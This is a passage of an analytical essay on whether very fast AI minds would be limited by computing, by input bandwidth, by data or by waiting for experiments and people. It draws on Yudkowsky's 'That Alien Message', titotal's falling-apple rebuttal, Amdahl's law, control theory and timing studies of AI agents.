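For a B200 with a 400-gigabit link, the threshold *C*/*B*, below which a task is I/O-bound, is about 5,600 operations per bit. Reading text takes at least 8 billion operations per bit, about 1.5 million times the threshold. The chip would use less than a millionth of the link's capacity, and the link would slow the chip only if it carried less than about 270,000 bits a second. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as reading, so it is even further from the threshold. Large training runs do strain networks, but that traffic is between the system's own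 chips. When the chip writes for a single user, memory slows it down long before the link could.

Processing video comes much closer to being I/O-bound than reading and writing do. The model performs 7 million operations per bit of video, about 1,300 times the data-centre threshold. But on a typical American home connection, *C*/*B* for the same chip is about 8.6 million, slightly more than the task needs. At its full rated speed, the chip could process 62 streams, but the connection delivers only 52. Present systems are therefore compute-bound or memory-bound when they read and write, but one that processed a lot of video over a slow enough link would be I/O-bound.

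Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that uses a similar ratio. His "embodiment factor" is a system's internal processing capacity divided by its rate of input and output, and it is very high for humans. Lawrence argues that people have to build deep models of the world and of each other because they can exchange so little information, and that a machine with fast connections might never need such models.

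The table makes this less clear-cut. The brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per bit of output but only 10⁶ per bit of input, and a language model reading text falls between the two. A chip's ratio is low, at 5,600, because its link is fast, yet the software on it performs billions of operations per bit of text. Genewein and colleagues note that models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human abstractions, but leave open whether that is enough.

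### Does richer input need more computing?

The two sides in a forum discussion, *Some thoughts pointing to slower AI take-off*, also disagree about the number of operations per bit. The post notes that reading and writing need very little bandwidth. A few kilobytes of text can describe a scene, whereas a video of it takes megabytes, and a person who was there would also have smells, feelings and memories. The author would be very surprised if AGI did not need input and output at least a few orders of magnitude richer than text, and expects this to delay AGI because computing is already scarce.

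One commenter answered that software can first reduce a scene to a map of its objects, their positions and where a robot could grip them. Such programs already ran in real time, and a language model could read the result. Narrow systems could also control the robot's movements, leaving the main model to give high-level commands. Another commenter said that a large increase in bandwidth doesn't necessarily require an equally large increase in computing.

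The video figures support the second commenter. A four-kilobyte description is 32,000 bits as plain text, or about 1,000 tokens. One minute of video is 300 million bits, over 9,000 times as many, but at 258 tokens a second it comes to about 15,500 tokens, so the model does only roughly 15 times as much computing.

That saving depends on throwing information away. One frame a second is enough to follow a cookery lesson but not to catch a ball. If the model processed all 30 frames, it would need about 460 times as much computing as for the description. The author is right that richer input takes more computing, and for a robot it could take a lot more. But the computing needed grows more slowly than the data, because most of the added bits are repetitive and a system can process them with little effort, as people do when they reduce a billion bits to ten.

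### When an ideal algorithm would run short of data

Better algorithms would lower the number of operations per bit, but for text it would have to fall a very long way. To reach the threshold of 5,600 operations per bit while reading, a model could use only about 95,000 operations on each token. That is enough for 48,000 weights, compared with Llama's 70 billion. An ideal reader might average that few operations if it skimmed nearly everything, but it seems far too few for careful study of every sentence.

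Whether computing or I/O limits a mind depends mainly on how much data it needs for each second of its own thinking. Suppose it needs only the 10 bits a second that people seem to use. On the B200 with the fast link, it would be I/O-bound only if human-speed thought took fewer than 56,000 operations a second. Even Yudkowsky's 286 does about 2 million. A mind that ran at human speed on the 286 would run about a billion times faster than a person on the B200 and use only 3 per cent of the link. On the home connection, it would be I/O-bound but could still run 26 million times faster than a person.

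If a mind took in everything the human senses deliver, about 10⁹ bits a second, the threshold would rise to 5.6 × 10¹² operations a second. Byrnes's upper bound for the brain, 10¹⁴, is above that, so computing would still be the limit. But he would lower his figure by another factor of perhaps 100, to 10¹², which would make the mind I/O-bound. Whatever its algorithm, such a mind could run at most 400 times faster than a person on the data-centre link, and at about a quarter of human speed on the home connection. If its input could be compressed as much as video, both limits would rise about 300-fold. These speeds assume recorded data, since a live camera films at the same rate however fast the mind runs.

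## How much more thinking can draw from the same data

A mind that thinks faster than its data arrives can use the spare time to re-examine the data it already has. Writers on superintelligence disagree about how much more it could learn this way, and much of the argument concerns a short story about a slow signal from space.

### A signal of one bit a second

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a pattern timed to when their light reaches Earth. Each change is one bit. After a month and a half and about 4.2 million bits (half a megabyte), the signal stops for ten years.

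Researchers soon notice that the bits come in groups of 32 and that the pattern nearly repeats every 512 groups, so they suspect a picture. After years of work, two theories survive. The picture is either a projection of objects in five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. To check that a theory does more than fit the data, researchers show new students only the first 32 of the 256 rows and see whether the students' models predict the rest.

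The first 128 bits of the second picture rule out the automaton. The third picture forces a major revision of the physics, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected. The senders are slow-witted creatures whose computers are simulating humanity's universe. Humanity takes over their world in three of their days, or half a billion human years.

In the story, researchers can do a huge amount of thinking about each bit. At one picture every ten years, a bit arrives every 75 seconds on average. If a million researchers work on the signal, and each brain performs Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they perform about 7.5 × 10²² operations per bit, compared with about a million that a single brain performs for each bit from its senses.

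Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his sensory data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, and might guess it from the first if it saw how a blade of grass bends. He means only that relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. The mathematics doesn't need any data, since Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry before Einstein used it.

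Yudkowsky accepts a limit on what anyone can learn from a given amount of data, but puts it far above anything in the story. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. With unlimited computing power, a reasoner could simulate every universe with simple physics and look for those in which the stars flicker in the observed order.

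The story's moral goes further than its plot. After millennia of pictures, humanity still doesn't fully know the senders' physics. It learns more partly by accessing the senders' internet and reading their physics papers, which report experiments humanity could not do.

### What three frames of an apple contain

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Titotal interprets the claim as one about deduction, since a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the right equations by chance. On this reading, three frames should make Newton's theory of gravity highly probable, and one frame each of an apple and some grass should make relativity fairly probable.

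The reply grants that the machine can decode the images, and that the first few frames rule out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, patterns disappear at one edge and appear at the other, and points near the centre move further than points near the edges. From these changes, a clever machine could infer a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could show that the apple is accelerating. After that, each frame adds less, because the twenty-first mostly repeats what the first twenty showed. Extra pixels don't necessarily help, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records almost nothing useful.

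The frames also contain no sign that masses attract each other. Two apples dropped side by side fall at the same rate, not towards each other. To a viewer who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against Newton. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, but in ten seconds that would move each of them only about a nanometre. (The post gives a tenth of this distance, apparently because it leaves out a division by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this attraction in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed balls weighing up to 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

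Many theories fit the frames, and most are simpler than Newton's. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture, so Ockham's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits, counts against it. Even a machine that suspected attraction could not tell how the force varies with distance, because the Earth's pull changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall.

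Relativity is even harder to detect. Astronomers tested it against Newton's theory using centuries of observations of Mercury, whose orbit drifts from the Newtonian prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and eclipse photographs of starlight bending near the Sun. Grass doesn't help, because the machine doesn't know its density or what holds it upright.

Titotal then reveals that both pictures in the post are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity. A machine that inferred relativity from them would have been wrong about what produced them.

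### Evidence between hypotheses

A small example shows why more thinking would not settle the matter. Suppose a mind considers three explanations of the frames: a planet below the floor is attracting the apple, the camera is in an accelerating rocket, or objects always move at a constant speed. The frames show the apple speeding up. The first two explanations each give such frames a probability of 0.8, and the third gives them 0.1, to allow for blurred measurements. Using Bayes' rule, the mind multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability it gives the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

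| Explanation | At first | Probability of such frames | After three frames | After three more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 25% | 0.8 | 44% | 49% |
| Rocket | 25% | 0.8 | 44% | 49% |
| Constant speed | 50% | 0.1 | 11% | 2% |

The evidence for one hypothesis over another, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under the first than under the second. Three frames provide log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits in favour of the planet hypothesis over constant speed. Between the planet and the rocket they provide log₂(0.8/0.8) = 0 bits, as would a thousand similar frames. Careful thought could correct a mistake in the 0.8, but if the two explanations predict the same frames, no calculation can tell them apart.

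As Yudkowsky himself states the limit, one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Picking out one of a million equally likely hypotheses therefore takes at least 20 bits. This limit is generous because it assumes that each bit bears on a different aspect of the question, whereas the pixels in a webcam picture mostly repeat one another or record irrelevant details.

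### Replies to titotal

One commenter on titotal's post argued that Newton's theory of gravity should not be the default over general relativity. Both theories predict nearly the same force between everyday objects, so observing that force favours neither. Newton's looks simpler to people who learned flat geometry at school, but a mind equally at home in curved geometry might find relativity about as simple. Titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and less code. The commenter replied that this confuses a simple law with one that is easy to simulate, as some of the most elegant equations in physics are extremely hard to solve by computer.

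Titotal and the commenter ended up fairly close to agreement. Titotal accepted that relativity may be the simpler theory for someone who knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but not for someone with three frames. The commenter didn't defend the claim about three frames.

Another reply compares the length of the laws of physics with the amount of data in an image. One commenter cited Yudkowsky's estimate that the laws take about 500 bits to write down, and another guessed less than a kilobyte. In Solomonoff induction, a 500-bit theory starts with a probability of around 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, so it needs about 500 bits of favourable evidence to offset that low starting probability. A black-and-white webcam frame of 320 by 240 pixels contains over 600,000 bits before compression.

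But the laws alone don't predict any pixels. Another commenter pointed out that a complete hypothesis also has to specify that there is a camera, where it is, and that it is on a planet with apples. These "bridge rules" take far more bits than the laws do, and an ideal reasoner might prefer a more complicated physics with simpler bridge rules. The commenter who had guessed a kilobyte then suggested a megabyte of bridge rules and about a gigabyte of video. Nobody has calculated either figure, but a gigabyte is much more data than three frames of video.

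The most important reply in practice is that no real system would start from nothing, and titotal agrees that a real AGI would be far less constrained. Astronomers can discover planets around other stars from a slight, regular dimming of the star's light because earlier experiments on Earth established the relevant physics. A system trained on human writing would likewise know general relativity before it saw an apple. It could then use its few bits of new data to choose between a handful of possibilities.

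Yudkowsky's literal claim seems to be right, but it is modest, because a mind that lists simple theories will include relativity even without webcam footage. Titotal is right that the frames give almost no reason to prefer relativity. Computing can produce unlimited hypotheses, but choosing between those that fit equally well takes new data.

### Structure that takes computing to find

Information theory has a theorem, the data processing inequality, that seems to make thinking pointless. Let *Q* be some fact about the world, *X* the data about it and *Y* anything calculated from *X*. Then

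*I*(*Y*; *Q*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Q*)

where *I* is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. By this measure a physicist who spends years on a set of measurements ends up with no more information than the measurements contained at the start.

The theorem ignores the cost of computing. The number in Rivest's puzzle fixes its two prime factors, for instance, but finding them takes an enormous amount of work. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore measure information relative to an observer with a limited computing budget. Of all the programs *P* that run within the budget, they take the one that minimises

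length of *P* + average of log₂(1/*P*(*X*))

where *P*(*X*) is the probability the program gives to the data. The second term is the number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that this observer can learn. The second term is its time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer.

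Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A fixed rule updates every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates from the starting row, which determines the answer. Under rule 15 the models quickly learned to predict perfectly, so there was little structure to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 they kept improving as they used more computing, and learned a great deal of structure. An observer with unlimited computing would apply the rule 48 times in all three cases.

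In another experiment, they had the models predict the result of four updates under rule 30 on a row of 32 cells, with *h* of the starting cells hidden. The computing the models needed grew exponentially with *h*, as it would if they tried all 2*ʰ* possibilities (about a thousand for ten hidden cells and a million for twenty). More computing removed every other source of error, but the fully trained models were still uncertain by *h* bits because they could not recover the missing cells.

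The order of the data can also matter. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final position first. The games were harder to predict when the final position came first, but models trained that way learned more and were later better at judging which side was ahead. This benefit required extra computing, as the two orders gave the same result at small computing budgets.

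Pictures contain much less learnable structure than text. In one large set of small images, over 99 per cent of the information was random detail such as exact pixel values. This supports titotal's point that a mind could learn far less from a webcam than its bit count suggests.

Even with unlimited computing, the structure that a model can extract depends on how much data there is. If a model's errors fall with the number of training tokens *D* according to the usual formula, in which one term shrinks as *D* to the power −*β*, the maximum is proportional to

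*D*^(1−*β*)

For DeepMind's Chinchilla, *β* was about 0.28, so ten times as much text contains only about five times as much structure. Finzi and colleagues add that vastly more computing might reveal much simpler programs behind natural data, such as a simulation of the basic laws of physics. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner could do that much computing, but Finzi and colleagues think no physically possible observer could.

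Learning more structure does not always mean learning anything useful, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) reports that training a system to extract structure doesn't necessarily make the structure useful. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), a system that generates its own practice problems learns almost nothing from those that are too easy or too hard for it, so the difficulty has to rise as the system improves.

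### What a limited mind has to ignore

Real minds also have to discard most of their data, because raw observations almost never repeat. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, gives the probability that any two of *k* observations are identical as about

1 − e^(−*k*²/2*N*)

where *N* is the number of possible observations, all equally likely. A black-and-white picture 18 pixels square has about 3 × 10⁹⁷ possible versions. Someone who looked at 30 such pictures a second for a century would have about one chance in 10⁷⁶ of seeing the same one twice. Real scenes are much less varied than random pixels, but the conclusion holds. To learn that dropped apples fall, a mind has to treat many different pictures as the same event.

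Li also proposes a "Semantic Constant", a limit on how complex a single step of thought can be. It equals the number of bits the mind could erase during that step with its available power, at Landauer's minimum energy per bit. Li argues that this limit forces any finite mind to think in something like language, but postulates the limit without testing it. The limit also seems far too loose to have that effect. At 20 watts and body temperature, a brain could erase 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second, several million times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second.

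### Training longer on the same text

Developers of language models already face a version of this problem, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. The simplest response is to train on the same text again. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), repeating text for up to four passes is almost as good as using new text, but the gains then fall off quickly.

Better methods get more out of the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. Its best recipe combines repeated passes, larger models, stronger safeguards against memorising and an ensemble of separately trained models. With 200 million tokens, the recipe's error levels off at an extrapolated value that ordinary training would need about five times as much text to match. On mathematical text the saving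 was 17.5-fold.

So computing can replace data up to a point, and then the error stops falling. Where it stops depends on the learning method as well as the text. Forethought estimated in a 2026 article on data bottlenecks that today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. People also learn from their other senses, and evolution gave them a head start, but the gap is so large that a better learning algorithm could probably get much more than five times as much out of the same text.

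### Better reasoned, less informed

In Hutter's analysis, an agent that speeds up while its environment doesn't makes better reasoned but less informed decisions. He finds the reverse when only the environment speeds up. For example, someone with slow colleagues would welcome faster replies, until there were too many to read.

A faster mind is less informed only when measured by its own clock. A mind a thousand times faster than a person does 2.7 years of thinking in one day, with one day's news to think about. When the day ends, it has the same data as one running at human speed with the same sensors, and has thought about it a thousand times longer.

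Extra thought can eventually stop helping. Hutter notes that many AI methods improve with more computing until they reach the best possible answer on simple, well-defined problems, but tend to level off below it on realistic learning problems. In noughts and crosses, a perfect strategy is easy to find, and further thought is useless after that. If intelligence in general has an upper limit, minds that have reached it can differ only in their speed and in the information they have.

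### Would a better learner remove the need for data?

Forethought argues that data shortages would slow a "software intelligence explosion" but not stop it. In such an explosion, AI systems take over AI research and quickly improve AI software without matching growth in hardware. Sceptics object that today's systems would need millions of examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought replies that the improved systems would invent a learning algorithm at least as data-efficient as a person's, and that human learning shows such efficiency is possible.

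Such an algorithm would still need examples, but far fewer of them. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, the machine would have about 300 years of recorded experience of each job. The bandwidth is easy to provide, because a thousand cameras sending 5 million bits a second each would use little more than 1 per cent of one data-centre link. The recording would take four months because people do their jobs at human speed.

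One of the argument's three assumptions is that the software explosion happens first. Forethought accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. A reader commented that the explosion might be impossible unless AI can learn as efficiently as a person, because good judgement about new research depends on learning from few examples.

Another assumption is that a learning algorithm developed inside a data centre would work in the outside world. Forethought makes a good case for this. A network trained on chess can't play go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both, and human brains that evolved for hunting can learn string theory.

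The last assumption is that companies would share their data. Many see this data as their main advantage over competitors, though Forethought expects high prices or exclusive agreements to persuade most of them. It guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

Forethought also concedes that two problems would slow the explosion itself. AI systems would understand their own new techniques less well than old ones, because there would be no large body of human writing about them. They would also have to produce training examples better than any human experts could supply. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time the explosion took.

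The case is strongest for work that people already do, because the evidence exists and a better learner could learn from less of it. The case is much weaker for questions that nobody has the evidence to answer. For example, even a perfectly efficient learner could not tell a planet from a rocket using titotal's three frames.

### When evidence runs out before computing

An ideal mind needs more evidence only once it has worked out what its remaining hypotheses predict and found that they all fit its data equally well. Until then, it is limited by computing. Computing is always the limit in proving theorems and choosing chess moves, which require no data beyond the axioms or the rules. It also limits the search for unnoticed patterns in existing scientific records. A faster processor or a better algorithm would speed up all of this work.

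A mind runs short of evidence soonest when the answer depends on a particular fact that has left no trace in its data. The hidden cells under rule 30 are one example. A commenter on titotal's post gives another, the position of an island on a planet around another star. A mind a million times faster runs short a million times sooner, and more outside bandwidth helps only if the extra data is relevant to the question.

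Extra thought can still help decide what to observe next. In the apple example, the mind could work out that if a planet is responsible, two apples dropped a kilometre apart should fall along lines that differ by about 0.009 degrees, because both lines point towards the planet's centre. In a rocket the lines would be parallel. If a yes-or-no measurement that was right 95 per cent of the time showed the lines converging, the probability of the planet would rise from 49 to about 95 per cent, which no number of webcam frames could achieve. The result takes up a single bit, but the mind has to wait for somebody to drop the apples and for them to land.

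## Waiting for replies, experiments and people

No network link can deliver the result of an experiment before the experiment produces it. Dropping two apples a kilometre apart, for example, yields one useful bit, but only once the apples land. A mind also has to wait whenever it needs one reply before it can choose its next question. Suppose a job takes 1,000 such exchanges with a distant computer, and each reply contains 1,000 bits and starts to arrive 0.1 seconds after the question. On a link that carries a million bits a second, the job spends 100 seconds waiting for replies to start and one second receiving them. With a thousand times the bandwidth, receiving them takes a millisecond, but the job still takes about 100 seconds.

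### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, who proposed the rule of thumb about one bit of I/O per instruction, also gave his name to a law about delays. In 1967 he pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest soon takes up most of the time. Waiting limits a fast mind in the same way. If waiting takes a fraction *f* of a task's time, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

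1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Suppose a task takes a person 100 hours, ten of which are spent waiting. A mind that thinks ten times faster cuts the other 90 hours to nine and finishes in 19, so it is 5.3 times faster overall. A mind that thinks infinitely fast still waits ten hours, so it is only ten times faster overall. The table shows the overall speed-up for three shares of waiting.

| Speed of thinking | 1% waiting | 10% waiting | 50% waiting |
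|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10 | 2 |

The law assumes that the faster mind waits as often as the slower one did. People often run an experiment because it is easier than working out the answer, and they organise their work around their own speed. A mind that could think for a century between experiments would probably organise its work differently.

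### Asking more at once

A mind can wait less often by sending questions together. To find one item among a million, it can ask 20 yes-or-no questions in turn, halving the list each time. It can also number the items in binary and ask for all 20 digits at once. Both methods need 20 bits of answers, but the second requires one wait instead of 20.

The batch works because the mind can ask for the fourth digit without knowing the third. When the next experiment depends on the last result, the mind can avoid waiting only by preparing for every possible result. Suppose a project has 20 yes-or-no experiments in a row, each lasting a week. To do two stages in one week, the mind runs the first experiment and both possible follow-ups at the same time, which makes three experiments. Doing *k* stages at once takes 2*ᵏ* − 1 experiments.

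| Stages at once | Experiments in total | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 124 | 4 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 2 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1 |

Halving the time takes few extra experiments at first, but later halvings take an enormous number. If each experiment had ten possible results instead of two, the bottom row would need about 10¹⁹ experiments.

A mind that can predict results can finish much sooner. It can launch all 20 experiments in the first week, designing each one on the assumption that its predictions for the earlier ones are right. Whenever a prediction turns out to be wrong, it has to redesign and rerun the experiments that follow. If each of the 19 predictions has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the project takes 2.9 weeks on average. If the predictions are no better than coin tosses, it takes 10.5 weeks. Speculative decoding uses the same method in language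 models. Extra thought can therefore reduce waiting if it improves the predictions.

AI agents give some evidence that thinking can replace exchanges with the world. An agent is a language model that does a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) gave one model a set of data-analysis tasks. It took an average of 18 rounds of tool use per task with its written-out reasoning switched on, and 109 with it switched off. The gap is unusually large because the model without reasoning kept repeating edits that failed. Another model also took fewer rounds with reasoning on, but the difference was smaller.

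Running trials in parallel takes more materials, animals or volunteers, and it isn't possible with things that exist only once. A government can't try two tax systems on the same country in the same year. Adding trials or participants also doesn't shorten any single trial, so a study of five-year survival takes five years whether it has 100 patients or 100,000.

### Replacing experiments with simulation

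Two participants in an online exchange about fast AI disagreed over how much simulation could help. One gave the example of designing a better engine. An AI does a decade of human design work in a day and produces 1,000 candidates. Factories build them all in a month, and a second month of running them hot and under heavy load substitutes for years of wear. Ten such rounds take about 20 months, compared with a century for human engineers, which is a speed-up of about 60. Thinking takes only ten days of that time, so a mind a million times faster would save less than two weeks.

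The other participant expected a mind with centuries of thinking time to write far better simulators and to use real experiments mainly to correct them. The participant also expected it to choose projects without slow steps, such as engineering cells, because biological material can double every couple of days and no casting has to cool. If simulation cut the ten rounds of engine building to three, the project would take six months.

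The first participant replied that simulations already run on fast processors, so a faster mind doesn't speed them up much. Published experiments are also a poor basis for a simulator, because researchers describe their methods vaguely and often leave failures unpublished. The disagreement is about how many new observations a good simulator of living cells would need, though neither side had a figure, and whether anyone could collect them within a few months.

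Simulation works best where people already know the rules exactly, as in chess or logic circuit design, and badly where small errors grow. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead requires starting measurements about a thousand times as precise, and at some point it is easier to wait and observe what happens.

### How many bits control needs

For systems in which errors grow, control theory gives a minimum bandwidth that no amount of thinking can replace. A person balancing a pole has to keep watching it, because any error in the estimated angle gets larger by itself. Several groups of control theorists proved, around 2000, how much information the controller must receive. If a system has unstable motions that grow as *e* to the power *λ₁t*, *λ₂t* and so on, the channel must carry more than

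(*λ₁* + *λ₂* + …) / ln 2 bits per second

This is the data-rate theorem for linear systems, whose response is proportional to the push. Each bit can at best halve the uncertainty about where the system is, so to keep up, the controller needs one bit for each unstable motion every time that motion's error doubles.

Take a weight on top of a light pole one metre long. Its growth rate is the square root of gravity divided by length, √(9.8/1), or 3.1 per second, so a small tilt doubles about every 0.22 seconds. The minimum is therefore

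3.1 / 0.69 ≈ 4.5 bits per second

Below that rate, the controller eventually fails to keep the pole balanced, however intelligent it is. A ten-centimetre pole falls faster, so the controller needs about 14 bits a second.

These numbers are small. The long pole needs less than half the rate of Zheng and Meister's typist, and a dial-up modem could carry enough data to balance 10,000 such poles at once. A real controller needs a margin above the minimum because sensors are noisy and motors are imperfect. It may also have to extract its few useful bits from a video stream, which takes computing. But a faster mind doesn't need a higher rate, because the pole still falls at the same speed.

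When an AGI controls an unstable machine, delay is usually a greater danger than low bandwidth. If each reading arrives a second late, a one-degree tilt will have grown to about 23 degrees by the time the AGI detects it. The AGI can often manage with little bandwidth, but it can't make up for delay by thinking harder.

### Where AI agents spend their time

AI agents can spend most of their time on work other than running the model. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) timed five kinds of agent on two computers, using models of up to 32 billion weights. When an agent answered questions by searching 115 gigabytes of documents, the search took 81 to 83 per cent of the time on one machine and up to 89 per cent on the other. In a chemistry task, working out the three-dimensional shapes of large molecules took 85 to 88 per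 cent of the time.

The second machine's faster graphics processor sped up the model, so the rest of the job took a larger share of the time, much as Amdahl's law predicts. For a coding agent, running code took 25 to 38 per cent of the time on the slower machine and up to 65 per cent on the faster one.

In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten applications. In five of them, the parts other than the language model took about as much time as the model or more. In one test, they replaced two of the models in a research agent with a version that wrote text 2.4 times as fast. The total running time fell from 14 hours to 10, which made the agent 1.4 times as fast overall.

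Other 2026 studies of coding and question answering include *AgentCgroup* (2026), *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) and *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026). The most realistic data come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. The last column of the table applies Amdahl's law to each result to show how much faster the job could become if the model took no time and everything else stayed the same.

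| Work | Share of time outside the model | Greatest speed-up | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running machine-learning experiments | 90% | 1.1 | Chang and colleagues |
| Searching a large document collection | 81–89% | 1.1–1.2 | Raj and colleagues |
| Operating a desktop computer | Over 70% | 1.4 | Chang and colleagues |
| Developers' own coding requests | 60% | 1.7 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Coding tasks, including start-up | 55–60% | 1.7–1.8 | *AgentCgroup* |
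| Coding tasks, local commands only | 39% | 2.6 | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* |
| Several sets of agent tasks, tools only | 13–48% | 2.1–7.7 | *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* |
| General assistant tasks, tools only | Up to 29% | 3.5 | Yuan and colleagues |

The shares vary so widely partly because they depend on the models, machines and tasks each study used. Yuan and colleagues ran mid-sized open models on two graphics processors of their own, and running the model took most of the time even on tasks with a lot of web searching.

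In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, calls longer than a minute made up only 4 per cent of tool calls but 85 per cent of the time spent on tools. Half the calls took 0.3 seconds or less.

People cause longer delays than tools do. Over whole sessions, the agents in Zhu and colleagues' data spent 92 per cent of the time waiting for the developer, though this includes sessions left open overnight. If each gap is capped at an hour, the share falls to 64 per cent, with 21 per cent for tools and 14.5 per cent for the model. By that count, an infinitely fast model would shorten the session by about a seventh. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a day's records from a commercial coding agent, where the median session was active for only 20 per cent of its duration.

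These measurements are weaker evidence about delays from contact with the outside world than they seem, because searching a stored collection, compiling a program and running its tests are all computing, done on ordinary processors instead of the model's graphics chips. In *AgentCgroup*, tests took up most of the time that one model's agent spent on commands. Engineers can speed this work up with better programs and more hardware, and Chang and colleagues shortened some coding tasks by giving them more processor cores. An ideal mind would presumably write faster tests, or prove that its program was correct and run fewer of them. It might also store more results for reuse, since repeated queries made up two thirds of all searches in one search service that Chang and colleagues examined.

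Only some of the delays would remain after such improvements, including the time a web server on another continent takes to answer and the time a developer takes to read. The timings measure how often and how long today's agents wait, but they don't establish a minimum for how often a more capable agent would have to wait.

### More code and the same reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of what happens when one stage of a job speeds up. It followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting.

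The average active developer's output doubled, from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Some of the rise may have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took roughly 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same developers.

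The company thus avoided much of the waiting by doing without the human reviewer, whom it couldn't make faster. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly drop. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and whose developers chose when to adopt it.

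Reviewing is one of several stages between writing a program and releasing it, and Amdahl's law can show how much those stages together limit the overall speed. Suppose a company's coding became three times faster but its finished products came out only 1.25 times as fast. If every other stage took as long as before, coding must have taken 30 per cent of the original time, and even instant coding would make the whole process only about 1.4 times faster.

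The study by He and colleagues can't show what would limit an ideal mind, because it describes work that a company had arranged for human programmers, with colleagues reviewing most changes. The company had already begun to rearrange that work. The study also doesn't measure how much checking a change needs. A mind that made fewer mistakes, or could prove that it had made none, would give reviewers less to do, though they might still want to decide whether the change was a good idea.

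### A fast mind in a slow world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the extreme case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a mind that does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. When somebody drops a teacup, it watches the cup sink towards the carpet for several hours. (For a fall of one metre, an hour and a quarter would be more accurate.)

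Bostrom expects such a mind to avoid the slow parts of the world, preferring to work with digital objects and talk to other fast minds. To handle physical things, it might use microscopic tools, because small parts can move back and forth faster than large ones. This approach suits work that can be done on computers or at a very small scale, but it would help little with growing a crop or persuading a parliament, because there the mind is trying to change the slow thing itself.

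Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a more detailed account in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI cleverer than a Nobel prizewinner, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks what would still hold them back. His list has five items:

- The outside world has its own pace. Cells, animals, machines and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
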